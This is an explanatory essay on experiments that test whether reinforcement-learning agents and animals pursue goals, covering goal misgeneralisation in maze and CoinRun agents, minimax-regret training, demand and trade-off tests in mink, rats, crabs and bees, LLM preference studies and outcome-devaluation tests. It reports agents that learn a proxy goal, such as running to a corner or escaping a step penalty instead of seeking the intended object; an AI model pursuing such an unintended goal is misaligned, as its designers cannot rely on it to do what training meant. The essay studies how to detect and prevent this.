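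*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* explains why a few separating levels may not be enough. Suppose a mouse can earn a reward of at most 1 per maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then loses at most 0.01 per maze on average. If training only gets agents to within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may well produce this mouse. The researchers prove more generally that if the share of separating levels is no larger than training's margin of error, some policy that pursues the wrong goal will count as good enough. The proof does not show that training will find such a policy.

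Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short. They measure the shortfall as regret:

regret = best possible return in a level − return the agent gets there

An algorithm called the adversary looks for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there but high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing mazes of the second kind until the mouse learns to go to the cheese. Ideally, training finds the policy that minimizes the worst average regret over all possible mixes of levels. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of this ideal is also within ε of the best possible return on any mix of those levels, including mixes in which the two goals nearly always conflict.

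Researchers tested the idea in three grid worlds. The first had cheese that was usually in a corner, the second had cheese that was usually on a dish, and the third had keys and chests. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents with the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels separated the goals in the corner and key games, and about 1 per cent in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2 per cent was enough, so there seems to be no single threshold.

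In the corner game, all the regret-based methods worked when 1 per cent of the levels were separating levels. In the key game, one of them did worse than ordinary training. That method estimated the best possible return in a level from the best return any agent had achieved there during training. This estimate is unreliable when chests are scarce, because agents rarely reach a high return by chance. When the researchers calculated the best possible return exactly, the same method did well in all three games, even with one separating level in 100,000. But an exact calculation requires solving every level first, which is feasible in a small maze but probably not in a complex environment.

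### Cues that nobody thought to separate

A test can only distinguish between cues that the experimenter varies independently. Moving the coin in CoinRun could not separate "move right" from "reach the wall", so Langosco and colleagues also ran a test with a permeable wall. The result supported "move right", but the agent starts every level at the left, so the result also fits "get as far as possible from the start".

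A mirror-image level, with the start at the right, would separate these two. But an agent that has only ever run to the right might get stuck, as Shah and colleagues' agent did when they turned its view upside down. A test that departs further from training can rule out more explanations, but it is also more likely to break the skill that makes the result interpretable. Shah and colleagues regard anticipating all the relevant kinds of variation as a core difficulty in preventing goal misgeneralisation, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout training.

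Part of the search can be automated. In minimax-regret training, an adversary can find levels that separate two goals even if no one specifies which cue distinguishes them. But it can only use levels that its generator can produce. When no training level separated the goals, the method worked only if the adversary could edit levels into ones that did. The method also needs a correct reward for every level the adversary finds.

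Armstrong and colleagues went further by using an algorithm to propose the candidate goals. It compared images from CoinRun's training levels with images from new levels, for which it had no reward information, and produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training on the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of levels, compared with 59.13 per cent for the standard agent. The algorithm found the right distinction, but it was given new levels in which people had already thought to move the coin away from the wall.

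## How much will the agent give up for what it chooses?

A preference test shows which option a subject takes when both are free. To learn how much an option matters to the subject, an experimenter can charge for it. In a consumer-demand test, an animal has to press a lever, squeeze through a gap or push open a weighted door to get something, and the experimenter raises the price to see when the animal cuts back or gives up. Economists describe how strongly buyers react to a price by its elasticity:

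elasticity = −(change in log consumption) / (change in log price)

Suppose a mink visits a compartment 20 times a day when the door weighs 0.5 kg, and the experimenter doubles the weight to 1 kg. The log of the weight rises by 0.69. If the mink drops to 15 visits, the log of its visits falls by 0.29, so the elasticity is 0.42. If it drops to 5 visits, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is below 1, the total weight the mink pushes in a day rises as the door gets heavier. Some researchers call a resource with an elasticity below 1 a necessity, and one with an elasticity above 1 a luxury.

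### What mink pay to swim

Fur farms keep American mink in wire cages about 90 cm long, with a nest box, food and drinking water. Wild mink patrol territories 1 to 4 km long and dive for prey. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink*, Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001) measured how hard farm-raised mink would work for activities that the cages prevent. In the set-up described in their manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, each of 16 mink lived in a farm cage with doors to seven more compartments. Six compartments each held one resource: a pool with water 20 cm deep, a raised platform, a second nest, toys, a plastic tunnel, or objects such as traffic cones that changed daily. The seventh was empty, to measure how hard the mink would work for extra space alone. The researchers loaded the entrance doors with six different weights, from 0 to 1.25 kg, for a week each.

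They calculated four measures of value: elasticity, the highest price a mink paid, its total spending over the six weeks, and the consumer surplus, which is the area under the curve that relates visits to price. The pool came first on all four.

The researchers also looked for evidence that did not depend on pushing doors. They shut 14 mink off from one resource at a time for 24 hours and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50 per cent when the mink lost their food and 34 per cent when they lost the pool, but did not rise when they lost the second nest or the empty compartment. Cortisol also helps the body release energy, and the rise after losing the pool was largest in the mink that became most active, so part of that rise may reflect exertion instead of frustration.

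Most of the mink could still open the heaviest door to several compartments, so the maximum weight they pushed was a poor measure of which of these they valued most. A second group of 16 mink faced doors of up to 3 kg and also had to push a door to reach their food, so the researchers could compare the other compartments with food. On average, the heaviest door they opened was 2.06 kg for food, 2.00 kg for the bath and 1.28 kg for toys.

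Counting visits can make a resource look less valuable than it is. As the doors got heavier, the first group of mink went through them less often but stayed longer, so for several resources the total time hardly changed. The measures also depend on what the animal can see when it decides. *Is out of sight out of mind?* tested six mink in the usual set-up and in one where the resources were distant and hidden when the mink chose. The second set-up changed the visit rate, the elasticity and the consumer surplus for some resources but not for others. Only the maximum door weight the mink would push was unaffected, which is a good reason to prefer that measure.

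Averages can also hide differences between animals. In a review, Vinke (2008) notes that most mink work hard for a swimming bath but some never use one, and concludes that swimming water is probably an incentive that creates its own motivation rather than an innate need. If so, seeing an animal work hard for something within reach does not show that the animal would miss it if it had never come across it.

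### Cold, electric shocks and hot feeders

An animal that pushes open a weighted door gives up only effort, whereas in a motivational trade-off it weighs one want against another, such as food against warmth. A cold and hungry animal has to decide which need comes first, although degrees of cold and grams of food have no unit in common. In *Pleasure the common currency*, the physiologist Michel Cabanac (1992) proposed that animals compare them in terms of pleasure.

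In *Influence de la richesse énergétique de l'aliment sur le comportement alimentaire* (1988), Swiergiel and Cabanac made seven rats cross a 16-metre zigzag maze at −15 °C to get from their heated home to food. The rats had two hours a day to eat. They got ordinary food, food with 30 per cent less energy, and food with 30 per cent more, each for ten days and in varying order. Rats with free access to food tend to eat more of it when it is poor in energy, but these rats ate the same weight of all three foods. They grew thinner on the poorest one, mainly because they ate little of it in the first three to five days. Swiergiel and Cabanac suggest that the rats ate according to how good the food tasted. The study apparently had no warm condition, so the comparison with free feeding relies on other experiments.

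*When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* (Brown and Birch, 2025) describes two studies of rats that had to cross a cold tunnel. In the earlier one, rats that crossed the tunnel to eat took fewer but larger meals, much as the mink made fewer but longer visits. In the later one, Balasko and Cabanac varied both the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of a drink at the end of it. Thirsty rats drank a little more with each increase in either, and the researchers could use these results to predict how much a rat would drink at an untried combination of warmth and sweetness. In much earlier experiments with electric shocks, rats stopped eating once the shock reached a certain level. The gradual change is better evidence of weighing, because a rat that acted only on its stronger want would switch abruptly.

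Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and rarely leave one unless another is available. *Changing priorities about protective shelters* (Elwood, 2025) reviews experiments that tested how strong an electric shock must be before a crab leaves its shell. Appel and Elwood housed crabs in either a preferred or less preferred kind of shell and shocked them every two seconds, raising the voltage each time. Crabs left the preferred shells at 17.7 volts on average and the less preferred ones at 14.99 volts.

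The two kinds of shell might conduct the shock differently, which could explain some of the gap. Another experiment avoids this problem by changing the water instead of the shell. The researchers raised the shock by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. Forty-one per cent of the crabs that could smell a predator left their shells, compared with 80 per cent of those that smelled a harmless animal and 95 per cent of those in plain water. The crabs that left did so at about the same voltage in all three groups. But a crab that stayed in its shell through 25 volts has no leaving voltage to record, so the share that left is the better measure.

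Shocks too weak to drive most crabs out of their shells still changed their behavior. After ten shocks of 8 volts, crabs that had stayed in their shells approached a new shell sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in than crabs that had received no shocks. Another study found similar changes a day later. A reflex that pulls an animal away from a harmful stimulus would not last that long.

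The crabs were feeling the shocks when they decided. *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022) tested whether bees could take harmful heat into account from memory. Each bee had two pink feeders and two yellow ones. One colour always marked a 40 per cent sugar solution, and the other marked a solution of 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. After several foraging trips, the researchers heated the feeders of the first colour to 55 °C.

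When all four feeders held 40 per cent sugar, the share of feeding at the heatable pair fell from 0.5 to 0.3 once that pair was heated. The weaker the sugar at the cool feeders, the more often bees fed at the hot ones. Sweeter sugar at the cool feeders drew bees away from the other pair more strongly when that pair was hot, although the evidence for this difference was modest (p = 0.039). Every bee had the unheated stage first, so the effect of heat is mixed up with that of experience, but this order does not affect comparisons between groups at the same stage.

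Bees cannot tell how sweet an unscented solution is without tasting it. At first they landed on a feeder and left without feeding an average of 2.45 times per trip, but by the last trip the average had fallen to 1.09. They had apparently learned to choose by colour or position before landing. In a follow-up described by Brown and Birch, ten bees landed in the same pattern when the feeders were empty. The sample is small, but the result supports the view that the bees were weighing remembered sugar against remembered heat.

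### A long walk through a maze

An artificial agent in a simulated maze has no muscles to tire and no body to chill. The only costs it can weigh are those that training attached to something it does or sees. A common one is a small penalty for every step, which encourages the agent to hurry. Consider a maze with the rewards that Brown and Young used, +1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step, and a limit of 200 steps. An agent that arrives on step 150 has paid for 149 steps:

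1 − 0.1 × 149 = −13.9

An agent that never arrives pays for all 200:

−0.1 × 200 = −20

Arriving late is better by 6.1 points, but only 1 of them comes from the object. The other 5.1 come from ending the episode, which saves the agent 51 penalties. With no reward for the object, arriving on step 150 would have returned −14.9, still well above −20. Even an object with a reward of −5 would have been worth reaching. Training could therefore have taught the agent to walk 150 steps to anything that stops the penalty, and an observer who watches it walk that far to a red cross may overestimate how much it values the cross.

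Discounting makes the numbers smaller but doesn't remove the problem. With γ at 0.99, the two returns are about −7.5 and −8.7, and the object accounts for 0.22 of the 1.12 difference between them.

The number of steps an agent takes is also a poor measure of how much it will give up to reach an object. An 8 by 8 maze has 64 squares, so the shortest route to any object takes at most 63 steps. An agent that arrives on step 150 has taken at least 87 more steps than it needed, and it probably got lost. The mink had to push a door of known weight to get to the pool. The equivalent in a maze is the length of the shortest route, which the experimenter can set.

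Some control conditions would help distinguish whether the agent values the object highly or is escaping the penalty. These controls have to change the training or what the agent sees in the test, because changing the reward during the test would not affect a frozen network.

One control is to make every episode last 200 steps, so that the agent keeps receiving the step penalty after it reaches the object. Reaching the object then adds 1.1 points whenever it happens, because the agent receives +1 instead of the 0.1 penalty on that step. None of this gain comes from ending the episode early. Another control is to train without a step penalty, so that the agent earns 1 for reaching the object and 0 for wandering. If agents trained in these ways still take long routes to the object, escaping the penalty cannot be the reason. But these are new agents with their own training histories, so the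 results can show that the penalty isn't necessary to produce the behaviour, but not what the original agent was pursuing. The comparison also needs many agents of each kind, trained with different random seeds.

To test a single agent, the experimenter can give it a second way to end the episode. In some training mazes, a grey door ends the episode without a reward. In others, a red cross ends it with a reward of +1. The agent never sees both in the same maze until the test, which puts the door nearby and the cross further on. An agent that has learned only to end the episode should take the door. One whose choices match the training reward should walk up to ten extra steps for the cross, because the penalty of 0.1 per step cancels out the +1 after ten steps. An agent that walks 30 steps past the door to the cross takes 3 points of penalties for a reward of 1, which is more than the training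 reward can justify.

Before drawing that conclusion, the experimenter has to check that the agent reliably goes to the door when nothing else is in the maze. Otherwise, the agent may be walking past the door because it doesn't recognise it. Swapping the two, so that the cross is nearby and the door is further on, would show whether the agent simply goes to whichever is further away.

With these checks in place, the experimenter can draw a demand curve, with the extra distance to the cross as the price and the share of mazes in which the agent walks it as the consumption. The distance at which this share falls to a half is roughly the most extra steps the agent will take to reach the cross. Repeating this with other objects would show whether those the agent chooses most reliably when they require no extra steps are also those it will walk furthest for. The experiment avoids one complication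 of the animal studies, because the agent can't make up for fewer visits with longer ones when reaching the object ends the episode.

Even a smooth demand curve does not show that the agent weighs anything during the test. Brown and Birch make a similar point about parasitic wasps, which have to decide when to stop laying eggs in one group of caterpillars and look for another. In some species, the chance of leaving depends on how many caterpillars the wasp has met there. On average, this comes close to the best balance between staying and leaving, but the wasp is following a fixed rule that evolved, not weighing the options itself. Training could likewise give a network a rule such as "take the door if the cross is more than ten squares away".

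A stricter test would use new combinations of penalties and rewards, like those for which Balasko and Cabanac could predict their rats' behaviour. Suppose the agent learns that blue floor carries a penalty in mazes without a cross, and then meets a cross with blue floor in front of it. If it moves over two blue squares for an object it strongly prefers but not for one it barely prefers, and turns back from six blue squares in either case, a rule about distance cannot explain its choices. An agent that stops at the blue floor may be avoiding the penalty, or the unfamiliar picture may have confused it. Testing it with a harmless floor of another new colour would help to tell these apart.

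### Does weighing costs require feeling?

Cabanac thought that his rats' trade-offs revealed their feelings as well as their priorities. As Brown and Birch reconstruct the argument, the cold felt bad and the sweetness felt good, and the rats kept drinking as long as the experience was pleasant on balance. Most later researchers claim less. Gibbons and colleagues consider the bees' behaviour consistent with a capacity for pain but "not a formal proof" of it, and Elwood draws much the same conclusion about crabs.

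The best-known objection is based on *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. The worm will cross a harmful barrier of copper or concentrated fructose to reach diacetyl, a chemical whose smell usually signals food. It is more likely to cross when the smell is strong, when the barrier is weak, or when it hasn't eaten for a few hours. Its outward behavior resembles that of a hungry rat that braves the cold.

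Researchers have mapped the worm's whole nervous system and can explain how the worm does this. One pair of neurons detects diacetyl and promotes moving forward. Another detects fructose and promotes turning back. A later neuron adds up the signals, so in some cases three neurons are enough for the decision. Hunger weakens a feedback loop that would otherwise strengthen the warning signal. Nothing in this circuit seems to represent food as distinct from its smell. If a mechanism this simple can produce a trade-off without feeling, trade-offs alone are poor evidence of feeling.

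Brown and Birch accept much of this but keep the test. They argue that nobody can rule out that the worm feels something, so the test does not fail just because the worm passes it. More importantly, they think the kind of trade-off and its mechanism matter. A hermit crab's decision can depend on a shell's size, weight, fit and colour, on what the crab remembers of the shell, and on which predators are nearby. Bees connect sugar and heat with colours that meant nothing to them before. In both cases the animal seems to weigh things it represents in the world around it, whereas the worm adds up signals from chemicals at its surface.

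They list seven mechanisms that could produce a trade-off. Four involve conscious feeling, for instance when an animal feels or remembers several things at once and acts on the strongest. One of the three that don't is a habit shaped by reinforcement learning with an unconscious reward signal. Such a habit is the obvious first explanation for a trade-off in a maze agent, because training can set an exchange rate between steps and crosses without anything that resembles a feeling.

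Brown and Birch also see weaknesses in the animal evidence. Nobody seems to have tested whether people can make such trade-offs just as well without conscious feeling. Pain may even make trade-offs harder, since someone who has just stubbed a toe will struggle to weigh options calmly. Brown and Birch conclude that trade-offs in rats, fish, crabs and bees provide some evidence of feeling, but that the worm's trade-offs have none of the features that would make them evidence of feeling.

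Researchers can inspect the mechanism inside a reinforcement learner. In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, the philosopher Butlin asks what a state inside such a system would have to do to be a valenced experience, one that feels good or bad. The state would have to pick out something that is happening or imagined, such as an action, a situation or a stimulus. It would also have to motivate a response that amounts to judging that thing good or bad, such as continuing or stopping an action, perhaps by changing what the system learns. A habit of turning left at a junction fails this condition, because the turn expresses no judgement of the junction. Butlin tentatively adds that the state should feed into further processing instead of causing an action directly. It must also be conscious, which the other conditions do not guarantee.

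Butlin applies this to a network without memory that learns by a model-free method, the kind used in the maze experiments. The reward comes only after the network has processed an image, so if an experience must arise during processing, the reward cannot have caused one that evaluates that image. The critic's estimates come closer to meeting Butlin's second condition because they evaluate situations and affect what the policy learns. But a trade-off in a frozen agent is not evidence that the agent is using these estimates, since the actor selects actions without them.

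Other designs come closer. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, uses a network to evaluate possible future positions as it plays, and these evaluations affect its choice of move without any reward or learning. Some transformers, the type of network behind language models, can take past rewards as input and adjust their later actions in response. Butlin treats many such evaluations as candidates for valenced experience. He is less inclined to include the outputs of a deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward of each available action, because they come at the end of the evaluation and are more like an urge to act than a feeling.

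Researchers have also run trade-off tests on language models. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) asked nine models to score points by choosing 1, 2 or 3. They told the models that choosing 3 would bring pain of a stated intensity or, in another version, that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. Four models mostly gave up the top score once the stated pain or pleasure passed a threshold. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) let three models move between virtual rooms of messages, sometimes for a fee. The models' choices often matched the interests they had stated, but their answers to a well-being questionnaire changed with its wording. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had seven models process passages about two meaningless "zones", and added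 a pattern of internal activity typical of pleasant or unpleasant text during the passages about one zone. This clearly shifted five models' later choice of zone, although the text was identical. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the pattern may have marked the zone as good or bad without being a state of the model's own. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews similar work and regards a common currency as only a weak marker of feeling, since a bored participant in an economics experiment can track values without feeling pleasure.

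These results do not carry over to agents that don't process text. Keeling and colleagues' game only describes pain, and a model can respond to the description because it has learned from human writing how people treat pain, which is the gaming problem again. Berg and Kaiser derived their patterns from written passages about states such as contentment and dread, but a maze network has never processed writing. A trial-and-error learner can weigh only the penalties it has encountered in training.

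## Does the agent stop when the outcome loses its value?

A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing because it expects the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger a press. While the rat is hungry and the food is good, both explanations predict the same behavior. Experimenters use outcome devaluation to distinguish them. After training, they make the food worthless to the rat and check whether the rat stops pressing.

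### Rats that went off their food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind regardless of what they did. Then, with no lever present, the experimenters made the rats dislike one of the foods by pairing it with illness. For the experimental group this was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food. The rats could then press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing. The rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group.

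If the rats had fallen ill while pressing the lever, the lever itself might have become unpleasant, and they could have stopped without any expectation about food. If the lever had delivered the disliked food during the test, they could have learned to stop from the bad results of pressing. With the food absent, the rats could connect the lever with their new dislike only through what they had learned in training about which food the lever produced.

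The control group had also been ill, which addresses the possibility that illness simply makes rats sluggish or wary. Adams and Dickinson also let the rats earn food again later, and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

Dickinson and a later collaborator, Bernard Balleine, are known for two criteria that a goal-directed action must meet. According to *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018), the agent must know that the action leads to the outcome, and it must be able to evaluate the outcome in light of its current needs and use this evaluation to decide whether to act. A rat that stops pressing in the devaluation test meets both criteria, while one that keeps pressing fails at least one, though the test does not show which.

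A companion test keeps the food's value the same but breaks the link between action and outcome. For example, pressing the lever might now prevent food that would otherwise have arrived. According to *The three principles of action*, a goal-directed rat also stops pressing in this test, while a habitual one keeps pressing. But the rat has to experience the new arrangement before it can respond to it, and a rat that learned only from reward would eventually stop too, so how quickly the rat stops is more informative than whether it stops.

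Whether a rat passes this test can depend on how much training it has had. De Wit and colleagues describe the usual finding that rats press less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. Psychologists call this persistent behaviour a habit.

### Stored values and recomputed ones

Reinforcement learning offers a mechanism for the behavior of each kind of rat. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes model-free methods, which store an estimate of how much reward each action brings, from model-based methods, which use a world model to predict what each action would lead to.

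Suppose an agent has two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar water, and has learned that each is worth 1. It chooses between them using the Boltzmann rule, which multiplies the difference between their values by a sensitivity, set here to 3. Because the values are equal, it picks each lever half the time. The experimenter then reduces the value of the pellets to 0 without giving the agent access to the levers. A model-free agent still picks each lever half the time, because its stored value for the pellet lever is still 1 and it has had no experience with the lever that would change it. A model-based agent predicts that the pellet lever will produce pellets, which are now worth 0, so it values the lever at 0. The difference between the levers is now 1, so it picks the sugar-water lever with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 95 per cent.

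The test has to withhold the food because a model-free agent could otherwise learn during the test to avoid the worthless pellets. Using the same numbers, suppose each press of the pellet lever delivered worthless pellets, and the agent moved its stored value for that lever a tenth of the way towards 0 each time. After ten presses the value would be 0.35. If the sugar lever was still worth 1, the agent would choose it about 88 per cent of the time, and an experimenter might mistake the agent for a planner. When neither lever delivers anything, a model-free agent that presses them equally often lowers both values equally, so no preference appears.

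Some agents are neither of these. An agent with a successor representation stores, for each starting point, how often it expects to visit every other place, with later visits counting for less. It stores the current reward at each place separately, and combines the two when it has to choose:

value of a choice = Σ (expected visits to a place × current reward there), summed over all places

Suppose the left arm of a T-maze leads to pellets and the right arm leads to sugar water. Ignoring discounting, the agent's entry for turning left is one visit to the pellets and none to the sugar water. When the value of the pellets drops from 1 to 0, turning left is worth 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0 and turning right is still worth 1, so the agent immediately turns right, as a planner would.

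Suppose the experimenter then swaps the far ends of the arms, so that the left arm leads to the sugar water. The agent learns this only from a few trials that start beyond the junction. Its entries for the junction still count visits along the old routes, so it turns right and gets the worthless pellets. A planner would update the changed links and turn left. In *Navigation through the complex world*, Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues (2023) make the general point that a successor representation adapts quickly to simple devaluation but slowly when actions start to have different consequences.

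An agent can pass a devaluation test without planning. Passing shows that the agent uses the outcome's current value, which a stored habit does not. Testing whether the agent also works out where its actions lead requires changing the route to the outcome.

### A network with nothing to spoil

None of this works directly on the maze-running mouse, because its frozen network never receives the reward. If an experimenter cut the reward for cheese from +10 to 0 before the test, the mouse would run to the cheese exactly as before. This would not show that the mouse had a habit, because the change would never have reached its network, just as a rat that had never been ill would have had no chance to learn that the food had lost its value.

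A new aversion affects a rat's behavior through the rat's bodily needs, memory and ability to keep learning. The frozen network has none of these, so an experimenter has to add at least one to devalue an outcome for it.

An agent can have needs if its observations include, say, a hunger reading and a thirst reading, and if food earns reward only when hunger is high. The experimenter can then set hunger to zero before the test. But if the agent has already encountered the levers while sated, it may have learned to ignore the food lever whenever the hunger reading is low. Ignoring the lever in the test could then be a habit cued by that reading. In a stricter design, the agent would encounter the levers only when hungry, and would encounter food while sated only in a room without levers. The test would then be the first time it encountered the levers while sated.

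Rats have to learn from experience how hunger changes the value of a food. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for an unfamiliar food. Balleine later made some of them hungry and tested them without reward. These rats pressed more than the others only if they had already eaten the food while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the food while full.

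Hunger can also affect pressing through the cues that accompanied the outcome in training, and *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) describes this as a separate influence. A sated agent might therefore press less because everything in the lever room has become less motivating, not because it expects food it no longer needs. Using one lever for food and another for water would help distinguish these explanations, since an agent that expects food from only one lever should reduce its pressing more on that lever when only its hunger is removed.

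Recurrent memory could also let an agent respond to the spoiled outcome while its weights stay frozen. A recurrent network carries some of its internal activity from one step to the next, so it could encounter the outcome early in an episode and act on that later. Training would have to make this information worth keeping, for instance by spoiling different outcomes in different episodes. But the more training resembles the test, the less we can conclude from a pass, so the test should spoil an outcome that was always good during training. The agent may also fail to use the information it has. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent received its past reward as an input and still followed a partner that led it to the wrong spheres.

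An agent with neither needs nor memory has to learn through further training that the outcome has lost value. The experimenter unfreezes the network, lets it learn in a closed-off area that the outcome is now worth less, freezes it again and tests it elsewhere. The mouse, for example, could be trained further in a tiny room where cheese earns nothing or carries a penalty, then tested in full-sized mazes.

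Testing a network that takes images as input raises a problem that mostly doesn't arise with a rat in a lever box. The cheese looks the same in the tiny room as in the large maze, so training the network to turn away from it in one may make it turn away in the other, simply because the same image filters are active in both. The network would then be responding differently to a picture, without recalculating where its moves lead. The extra training might also damage the mouse's ability to navigate. It is therefore better to include a second outcome that keeps its value, and to check that the agent goes there instead of merely giving up on the first. Hiding the devalued outcome until the agent has chosen its path would prevent the sight of it from affecting the choice.

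### Tests that researchers have run

The closest machine counterpart of devaluation uses a separate learning phase. *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test, modelled on tests from neuroscience, to measure whether a learner behaves as if it were planning. LoCA stands for Local Change Adaptation. The environment has two end points, and at first reaching one earns 4 and reaching the other earns 2. Once the agent has learned this, the first reward drops to 1. The agent then trains only in a small zone around the first end point, and leaving that zone ends the episode. It therefore learns of the lower reward but sees nothing of the rest of the environment during this training.

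The drop is large enough to reverse the best choice almost everywhere. From a square where the agent would reach either end point on its 12th step, with a discount of 0.97, the first end point was worth 4 × 0.97¹¹, or 2.86, and the second was worth 1.43. After the change, the first is worth only 0.72. An agent that applies what it learned in the zone to the rest of the environment should turn round and head for the second.

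In the final phase, van Seijen and colleagues let the agent train everywhere, and paused its learning at intervals to see how often it reached the better end point. Their measure of failure is

regret = Σ (1 − share of test episodes that end at the better end point) × training steps between tests

In a grid of 25 by 4 squares, a learner that built a model and planned thoroughly with it had a regret of zero. It changed its policy before revisiting the rest of the grid. Sarsa(λ), a model-free method, had a regret of 14,920, equivalent to failing every test for that many training steps. Q-learning, also model-free, had a regret of 39,520. A learner that had the same kind of model as the thorough planner but updated the value of only one square at a time had a regret of 1,720. The thorough planner's regret stayed at zero even when it was made to learn ten times more slowly, so the test was not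 just measuring how fast an agent learns.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, made the test more like the one for rats. They tested the agent during the second phase, with learning frozen and starting points across the whole environment, so retraining across the environment could not explain a change in its behaviour. They kept the retraining as a check, because an agent that still did badly after it might be unable to learn the new task at all.

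Three simple model-based learners had done equally well before the change, but only one of them turned round afterwards. The second updated only the value of the square it was on, so the values outside the zone stayed the same. The third predicted two steps ahead but assumed that the second step would follow its old policy. Both of these learners mostly moved back and forth and earned nothing, while model-free Sarsa(λ) kept going to the devalued end point and collected its reward of 1. Sarsa(λ) scored higher than both even though it was still going to the devalued end point, so where an agent goes after devaluation is more revealing than how much it earns.

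Wan and colleagues then tested two deep networks, PlaNet and DreamerV2, both of which learn a world model from images. Each controlled a simulated arm with two joints and had to move its tip to one of two targets in opposite corners. Both adapted poorly to a local change in reward. Van Seijen and colleagues had earlier found that MuZero, a network that plans with a learned model and plays Atari games well, also failed to adapt effectively on a version of a classic task in which a car has to get up a hill. These results show that an agent can have a world model and still behave, in this test, much like a rat acting out of habit. The systems date from 2019 and 2020, so the results may not hold for newer ones.

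Part of the difficulty is that such agents learn from a store of past experience. An agent that keeps replaying old episodes goes on learning the old reward, but if it discards them, it may forget the rest of the environment. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) tries to solve this by discarding old experience only from the area where new experience is coming in. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks a goal, since the agent may be acting on an outdated record of what the outcome is worth.

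Other researchers have built agents to reproduce the effect of long training on rats. In *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a simulated agent consults its model only when this seems worth the time. It changed its behaviour right after devaluation when it had trained for 40 trials but not when it had trained for 240, because by then its stored values for the two options were so far apart that it no longer checked them against the model.

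Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, ran a similar test on an agent that sees a T-maze through a simulated camera and learns by trial and error. The left exit earned 1,000 points and the right exit 500. The agent forms a habitual intention from what it sees, and a goal-directed intention from what it sees together with an image of the place it is meant to reach. It acts on an average of the two:

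intention = (habit / σ²ₕ + goal / σ²₉) / (1 / σ²ₕ + 1 / σ²₉)

Here σₕ and σ₉ are the uncertainties of the habitual and goal-directed intentions. As a simplified illustration, let −1 mean left and +1 mean right, and suppose the habit favours left and the goal favours right. If both uncertainties are 1, the average is 0. If practice has halved the habit's uncertainty, the average is (−4 + 1) / 5 = −0.6, and the agent goes left.

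Han and colleagues trained agents for 40,000, 80,000, 160,000 or 320,000 steps, with 50 random seeds for each, and then devalued the left exit. In the first two trials afterwards, many of the agents trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps switched to the right exit. Far fewer did after longer training. Some headed for the left exit first and then turned back.

The pattern matches the one in rats, but the test is easier in one important respect. Adams and Dickinson's rats had to connect a lever with a food that had made them ill. Han and colleagues devalued the left exit by replacing the agent's goal image of it with one of the right exit, which gave the agent its new destination directly. Their experiment shows that a habit can override a goal in a network of this design, but it provides little evidence about whether an agent without a built-in goal image, such as the maze mouse, is pursuing an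 outcome at all.

### Two reasons for carrying on

Both simulations turn practice into habit because their designers built in a mechanism for it. The effect is surprisingly hard to produce in people. De Wit and colleagues report five attempts, made between 2011 and 2016, that all failed.

In the first, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. A square on the left or right of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. One group of 36 had two training trials with each signal, and another group of 38 had 33 trials with each. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the participants so, and continued without giving any shocks. A habit would have made students keep pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but longer training did not produce more of these needless presses. A version with loud noise and a task with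 rewards gave the same result. The last two attempts failed to replicate the one published experiment that had found the effect, in which people who had pressed keys for snacks over three days were less sensitive to devaluation than people who had trained for one day.

Longer training therefore may not make an artificial agent's behaviour more habitual. Nor does it prove habit if an agent keeps responding after the outcome loses its value. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test in which people had seemed to respond out of habit, and found that their knowledge of outcomes could have guided those responses.

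An agent that keeps working for a worthless outcome may do so because it has only a weak record of which action earns what, or because the link from cue to action is too strong. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposed a machine experiment to distinguish these causes, with the aim of understanding compulsive behaviour. In an experiment by Gillan and colleagues, patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did, and also knew less about which outcome each response earned. The two competing explanations are weak goal-directed control and excessive habit. De Wit and colleagues failed to produce habits through long training. They think this favours the first explanation, because long training should have worked if repetition built strong habits.

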